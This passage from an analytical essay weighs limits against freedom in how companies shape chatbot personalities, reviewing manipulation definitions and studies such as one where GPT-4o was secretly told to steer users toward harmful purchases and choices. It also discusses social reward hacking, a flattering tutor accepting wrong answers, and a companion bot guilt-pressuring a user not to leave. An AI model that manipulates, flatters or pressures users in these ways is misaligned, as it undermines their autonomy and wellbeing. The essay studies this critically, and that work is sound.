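That example suits the third account, which treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. A doctor might make clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient might take it to avoid upsetting them. Misdirection is a counterexample, because a salesperson who keeps a customer from noticing the cheaper model puts no pressure on anyone.

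Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers most examples, though it doesn't explain what the two have in common. It is probably good enough for judging chatbots. By this definition, a company defending its product must show that the chatbot neither tricks nor pressures users, since a plea can pressure someone who sees through it, and a relaxed, friendly answer can mislead.

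Many definitions also require an intention to manipulate, which a chatbot may not have. Noggle's survey describes several ways around this problem. Michael Klenk, for example, argues that people manipulate when they don't care whether their method gives the other person good reasons. This fits how developers can train a chatbot to persuade. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, regardless of whether the reasons in it were good, although many of the replies did contain accurate facts.

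### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer definitions that a developer could apply to a chatbot's replies. They draw the usual distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, but add that a manipulative reply must be likely to impair people's decision-making.

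They also separate harmful outcomes from harmful methods of persuasion. If a chatbot uses good evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily and the person then develops an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful even though the chatbot's method was sound. If it had shamed the person into a diet that did them good, the method would still have harmed their autonomy. Developers have more control over their chatbot's methods than over the outcomes, which they often can't predict. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

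El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite medical research and mock a client's body in the same session. Trust and rapport can help either kind of influence, because people listen more readily to someone they like, whether the argument is good or bad. The paper lists politeness, praise, agreeableness and claims of a relationship among the features that build rapport. Many of these are what companies mean by a warm personality. El-Sayed and colleagues see some risk in any rapport with an AI, because it can suggest feelings that the system doesn't have.

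### An experiment with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when a chatbot secretly works against its user. They randomly assigned 233 people to talk with GPT-4o about either purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and clothes from an online shop) or emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

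Each problem came with four options, one of which the researchers considered best. The other three, such as buying a cheap product with a costly subscription or blaming oneself for the conflict, were harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the chatbot for at least ten turns.

The neutral chatbot had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one had a secret target among the harmful options. Its instructions promised 100 points for steering the user to that target, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third version had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option:

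| Type of decision | Neutral chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. The difference between the chatbots is large either way, about 27 percentage points by the abstract's figures and 33 by the others.

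The list of tactics made no clear difference to these shares, and the researchers conclude that a hidden aim is enough to influence people. But even without the list, the manipulative chatbot had information about each user's personality and instructions to consider the weaknesses that came with it. A shopping assistant that earned a commission but had no such information or instructions might do less harm.

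Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful (76% to 87%, depending on the group). When asked for general comments, 13% of those who discussed purchases with the hidden-aim chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics. Among people who discussed emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. Nobody asked participants directly whether they suspected anything, so the shares who did could be higher.

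The choices were imaginary, and people might have been more careful with real money. The researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to influence, and didn't vary the chatbot's personality. The version given a list of tactics most often tried to make people feel good, which it did in 46% of its replies about emotional problems, compared with 5% for guilt trips. This version did no better than the one without the list, so the experiment doesn't show that the pleasant manner changed people's decisions.

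### The argument for limits

Sabour's chatbots had a deliberately harmful aim. The argument for limiting how companies shape a chatbot's personality has to cover ordinary products too. It runs roughly like this:

1. Influence that doesn't work through reasons weakens a person's autonomy.
2. A chatbot's chosen personality works partly through trust and feeling.
3. Users neither see nor choose how the company shaped that personality.
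4. The company therefore needs a good justification for shaping it.

Influence that works without giving reasons does not always weaken autonomy. A good teacher's enthusiasm can get a bored pupil to attempt a hard problem, and a therapist's warmth can help a client face something frightening. Both work through feeling and can leave people better able to run their own lives.

Even manipulation may sometimes support autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend seems to have done the right thing overall, although honest help would have been better. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation doesn't take away people's ability to choose. Someone who thinks manipulation undermines autonomy can reply that people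 who choose on false information are less able to get what they want.

Influence arguably weakens autonomy when it makes people worse at judging their own reasons. Fear of a real danger can help someone judge well, but guilt about abandoning a chatbot is likely to impair their judgment.

There is strong evidence that a chatbot's personality affects attachment through trust and feeling, but weak evidence that it affects opinions this way. In the four-week trial of friendly chatbots, people became more attached to them, but in political experiments the number of factual claims explained much of the persuasion. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) tested personality more directly in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 people in Britain discuss proposals such as higher taxes for the rich with an extroverted or introverted version of GPT-5, which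 argued for or against the proposal.

People found the extroverted version of the chatbot warmer (3.42 compared with 3.03 on a five-point scale) and exchanged slightly more messages with it. But the two versions changed opinions by almost the same amount, 0.198 and 0.200 points. The conversations lasted only three to five minutes, so the experiment can't show how months of growing trust would affect persuasion. The researchers also didn't fix the arguments each version used, so a difference in content could have hidden a small effect of personality.

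Participants were also poor judges of what had persuaded them. They rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more persuasive, more trustworthy and warmer, but their opinions changed more after they talked with one that disagreed. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to change their opinion.

Users have some choice over how a chatbot behaves. ChatGPT has a menu of personalities, and many people pick a companion app for a particular character. But someone who selects "Friendly" sees only a label, not which replies the company rewarded in training or whether it measured success by how long people stayed. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes settings that a person consciously chooses from adjustments that a system infers from behavior. If a chatbot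 grows more flattering because its user lingers over compliments, it has adapted to the user without the user choosing the change.

A company has to give its chatbot some personality, but it doesn't have to choose the one that lonely people find hardest to leave. The company might argue that choosing a personality can't be wrong because every chatbot needs one. People also defend government "nudges" this way, and Noggle's survey includes a reply to this kind of defense. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

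How much justification the company needs should therefore depend on what the personality does. Ordinary politeness needs almost none, but a manner the company has tuned to lengthen conversations with people in distress needs a great deal, and higher revenue wouldn't be enough to justify it.

### The argument for freedom

Adults often choose to be influenced. They watch films that make them cry, pay trainers to push them and listen to radio hosts who share their politics. Someone who wants a chatbot to comfort them, or an opinionated one to argue with, is making the same kind of choice. A law that forbids this choice for the user's own good is paternalistic, because it puts the lawmaker's judgment of the user's interests above the user's own.

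Protecting autonomy can become an excuse for taking choices away, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this danger, especially for people outside the elite. If officials assume that anyone who enjoys a companion app must be its victim, no user can show that they made a real choice. The four-week trial gives this worry some support, since the average participant ended with wellbeing no worse.

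The argument from autonomy depends on the choice being the user's own, but the chatbot may have helped create the preference behind it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers usually treat a user's goals as fixed before the conversation starts, though a long relationship with a chatbot can change them. The paper uses the term "socioaffective alignment" for making an AI serve its user's goals while taking this influence into account.

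The corresponding failure is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape what people want in order to meet a short-term target, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of their wellbeing. The paper opens with a blogger who unintentionally fell in love with a chatbot and felt "emotionally hijacked". *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) criticises companion apps more harshly, arguing that they exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity.

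Every preference has a cause. Someone may take up running because a friend runs, and nobody would call that preference false. So a product's influence on a preference isn't enough reason to dismiss it. A better test is whether the person would still endorse the preference after learning how it arose, and whether they could act against it if they no longer endorsed it.

Suppose a man knows that his companion app makes money from his time, enjoys it anyway, and took a week off from it without difficulty. The case for leaving him alone is strong. Elena's case is different because she has made clear that she wants to leave by saying goodnight, and Nova's replies press her to change her mind.

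Respecting the user can also be ambiguous because, as Kirk and colleagues describe, a person's present and future selves can conflict. Someone may want another hour of sympathy from a chatbot at one in the morning, then wish at noon that they had gone to bed. A company that counts only the late-night choice does not fully respect that person.

### What happens when users control the personality

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is one possible answer to the concern that companies choose it for them. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. Participants talked with it about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and the problems of leading a team. They set all the sliders at the start and could change one after each exchange.

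Participants valued the control, and some used it to correct an unwelcome influence. One noticed that a harsh version of the chatbot was affecting how they saw their team and their own ability to lead. This is a good reason to let people adjust a chatbot during a conversation as well as before it.

However, a quarter of participants said that moving the sliders had little effect, and one found it hard to imagine how all the settings would combine. Participants also trusted this chatbot more than they had said they trusted AI in general (3.85 compared with 3.57 on a five-point scale). The study had no comparison group without sliders, so the increase may have come simply from having a pleasant conversation. If the sliders did cause it, people may trust a chatbot more because they chose its manner, even though its facts are no more accurate.

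Users may also choose badly if they mistake agreement for reliability. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their trust in a deliberately objective chatbot at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for an ordinary one that was already quite flattering. Users exercise autonomy when they knowingly give up some honesty for comfort, but those who pick the flattering chatbot because it seems more trustworthy misunderstand what they are getting.

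### The same questions in three settings

Neither argument is stronger in every setting, because the settings differ in ways that matter to autonomy. The table describes typical cases, and a particular product could be better or worse.

| Question | Mental health | Education | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does the influence serve? | The user's recovery, or the company's interest in longer use | The pupil's learning, or the wish for a quick answer | The voter's understanding, or one side's campaign |
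| Does the user know about it? | Usually knows it's an AI, but not what the company rewards | Often assumes that praise means progress | Can recognize a campaign bot, but not a slight slant |
| Are the claims accurate? | Claims about feelings or confidentiality may be false | Errors are easy to check, but not for a beginner | Facts may be true but one-sided |
| How vulnerable is the user? | Often very, especially in a crisis | Young and new to the subject | Varies, and many lack time to check |
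| How easy is it to leave? | Hard for someone who is attached | Hard if the school requires it | Easy, though a changed opinion may remain |
| Who else does it affect? | Family and friends | Mostly the pupil | Everyone the election affects |

In mental health, users' ability to leave is especially important because attachment is part of what makes the chatbot useful. A therapy chatbot has failed if people trust it but can't do without it. In education, accuracy matters most, and appeals to free choice are weaker because the pupils are children and often didn't choose the tutor.

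A rule about political chatbots needn't be paternalistic, because a voter's choice affects other people. But democracy depends on people trying to change each other's minds, and a government that restricted persuasive chatbots might target its opponents first. Requiring factual honesty and disclosure of which side a chatbot promotes is safer than limiting how persuasive it may be.

### Four cases

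Imagine a man with social anxiety who has avoided phoning his landlord for three weeks, although his heating is broken. He has told a therapy bot that he wants to stop avoiding the phone. The bot writes, "The first minute will probably feel awful. You said you wanted to get past this, so could you call now and tell me how it went?" He likes the bot, which makes him more willing to try.

The bot is using his trust, but for a goal he set himself, and it is honest about the discomfort. He can say no. This influence seems justified, as long as a clinician would consider the step suitable for him. It would become manipulative if the bot added, "I'll be terribly hurt if you don't call." Like the doctor in the earlier example, the bot would then be using a feeling to pressure him, though the doctor's feeling is real and the bot has no known capacity for hurt.

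The flattering tutor that accepts Leo's wrong answer about fractions is easier to judge. Leo may well prefer this tutor, but he doesn't know that he is giving up correct arithmetic for praise. The company may not have meant to mislead him, but that matters little because he can't spot the error himself. Limiting this kind of flattery has almost no downside, since a tutor can correct him and still be kind.

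Suppose Priya asks a chatbot about a ballot measure on rent control. It gives her seven true facts about the drawbacks but leaves out that the measure could let some tenants stay in their homes. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can make persuasion harmful, but most people accept it from lawyers and political campaigns.

The two chatbots differ in what Priya can reasonably expect from them. If the chatbot begins by saying that it is campaigning against the measure, she knows to look elsewhere for the other side. If she asks a general assistant a neutral question, she expects both sides, so leaving one out misleads her. The openly partisan chatbot may change her opinion just as much, since people can find a source's facts convincing even when they know it is partisan. But its disclosure gives her a fair chance to check what it tells her, and she doesn't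 get that chance with the slanted assistant.

Nova's plea does badly on nearly every question. It serves the company's interest in Elena's time, rests on an unsupported claim that Nova suffers, and targets someone who is already losing sleep. Elena notices the influence, so the hidden-influence account wouldn't cover it, but the plea is clearly a form of pressure, even if European authorities couldn't prove serious harm.

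The best objection is that Elena might enjoy a dramatic character. If she had switched on a "clingy" mode, the pleading would be closer to fiction she had chosen, and the case for stopping it would be weaker. Otherwise, Nova should just say goodnight. A rule requiring a polite goodbye would protect her choice, because she could still talk to Nova all night whenever she wanted.

### What the remedies do for autonomy

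Disclosure doesn't restrict users' choices, and it works best when it tells them something they need for their decision. Participants in the study by Sabour and colleagues already knew they were talking to an AI, so a notice saying only that would have helped them little. They needed to know that the chatbot was trying to sell them a particular product. A companion app might usefully disclose that the company earns more when people stay longer. Such notices can still fail if nobody reads them, and Sabour and colleagues didn't test one.

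User settings give people more options if they understand them. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend ready-made personalities with labels such as "Blunt Expert" and clear feedback on what each change does. Settings should mainly affect tone, so a student who chooses a gentle tutor should get the same corrections as one who chooses a strict tutor. Companies could also let people set a bedtime limit during the day, when they can decide better than at one in the morning.

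Accuracy rules support autonomy directly, because people reason better from true information. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, such a rule mainly held back the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories. But these rules don't catch a one-sided selection of accurate information, like the one Priya received. They also need exceptions for fiction and role-play, and someone has to decide what counts as accurate. Letting someone decide is reasonable for arithmetic or drug doses but much riskier for disputed political claims.

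Friction means making something slightly harder to do. Kirk and colleagues suggest that it could keep people's skills from wasting away. For example, a tutor might ask for an attempt before it gives a hint, or a companion might suggest a break after an hour. Friction itself steers people without argument, so it is easier to justify when adults can switch it off. It should never make leaving harder. Nova's plea is also friction, but it works against what Elena has just said she wants.

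Age limits openly override users' choices. They are easiest to defend for children, whose judgment is still developing and for whom adults already make many decisions. But a broad ban would affect a 16-year-old who has nobody else to talk to, and age checks could force adults to prove their identity before they confide in a chatbot. Limits on particular features have smaller drawbacks. A company could block romantic role-play and pleading for minors while leaving homework help and crisis information available. These limits would not protect Elena, who is an adult, so a rule about polite goodbyes would have to cover users of every age.
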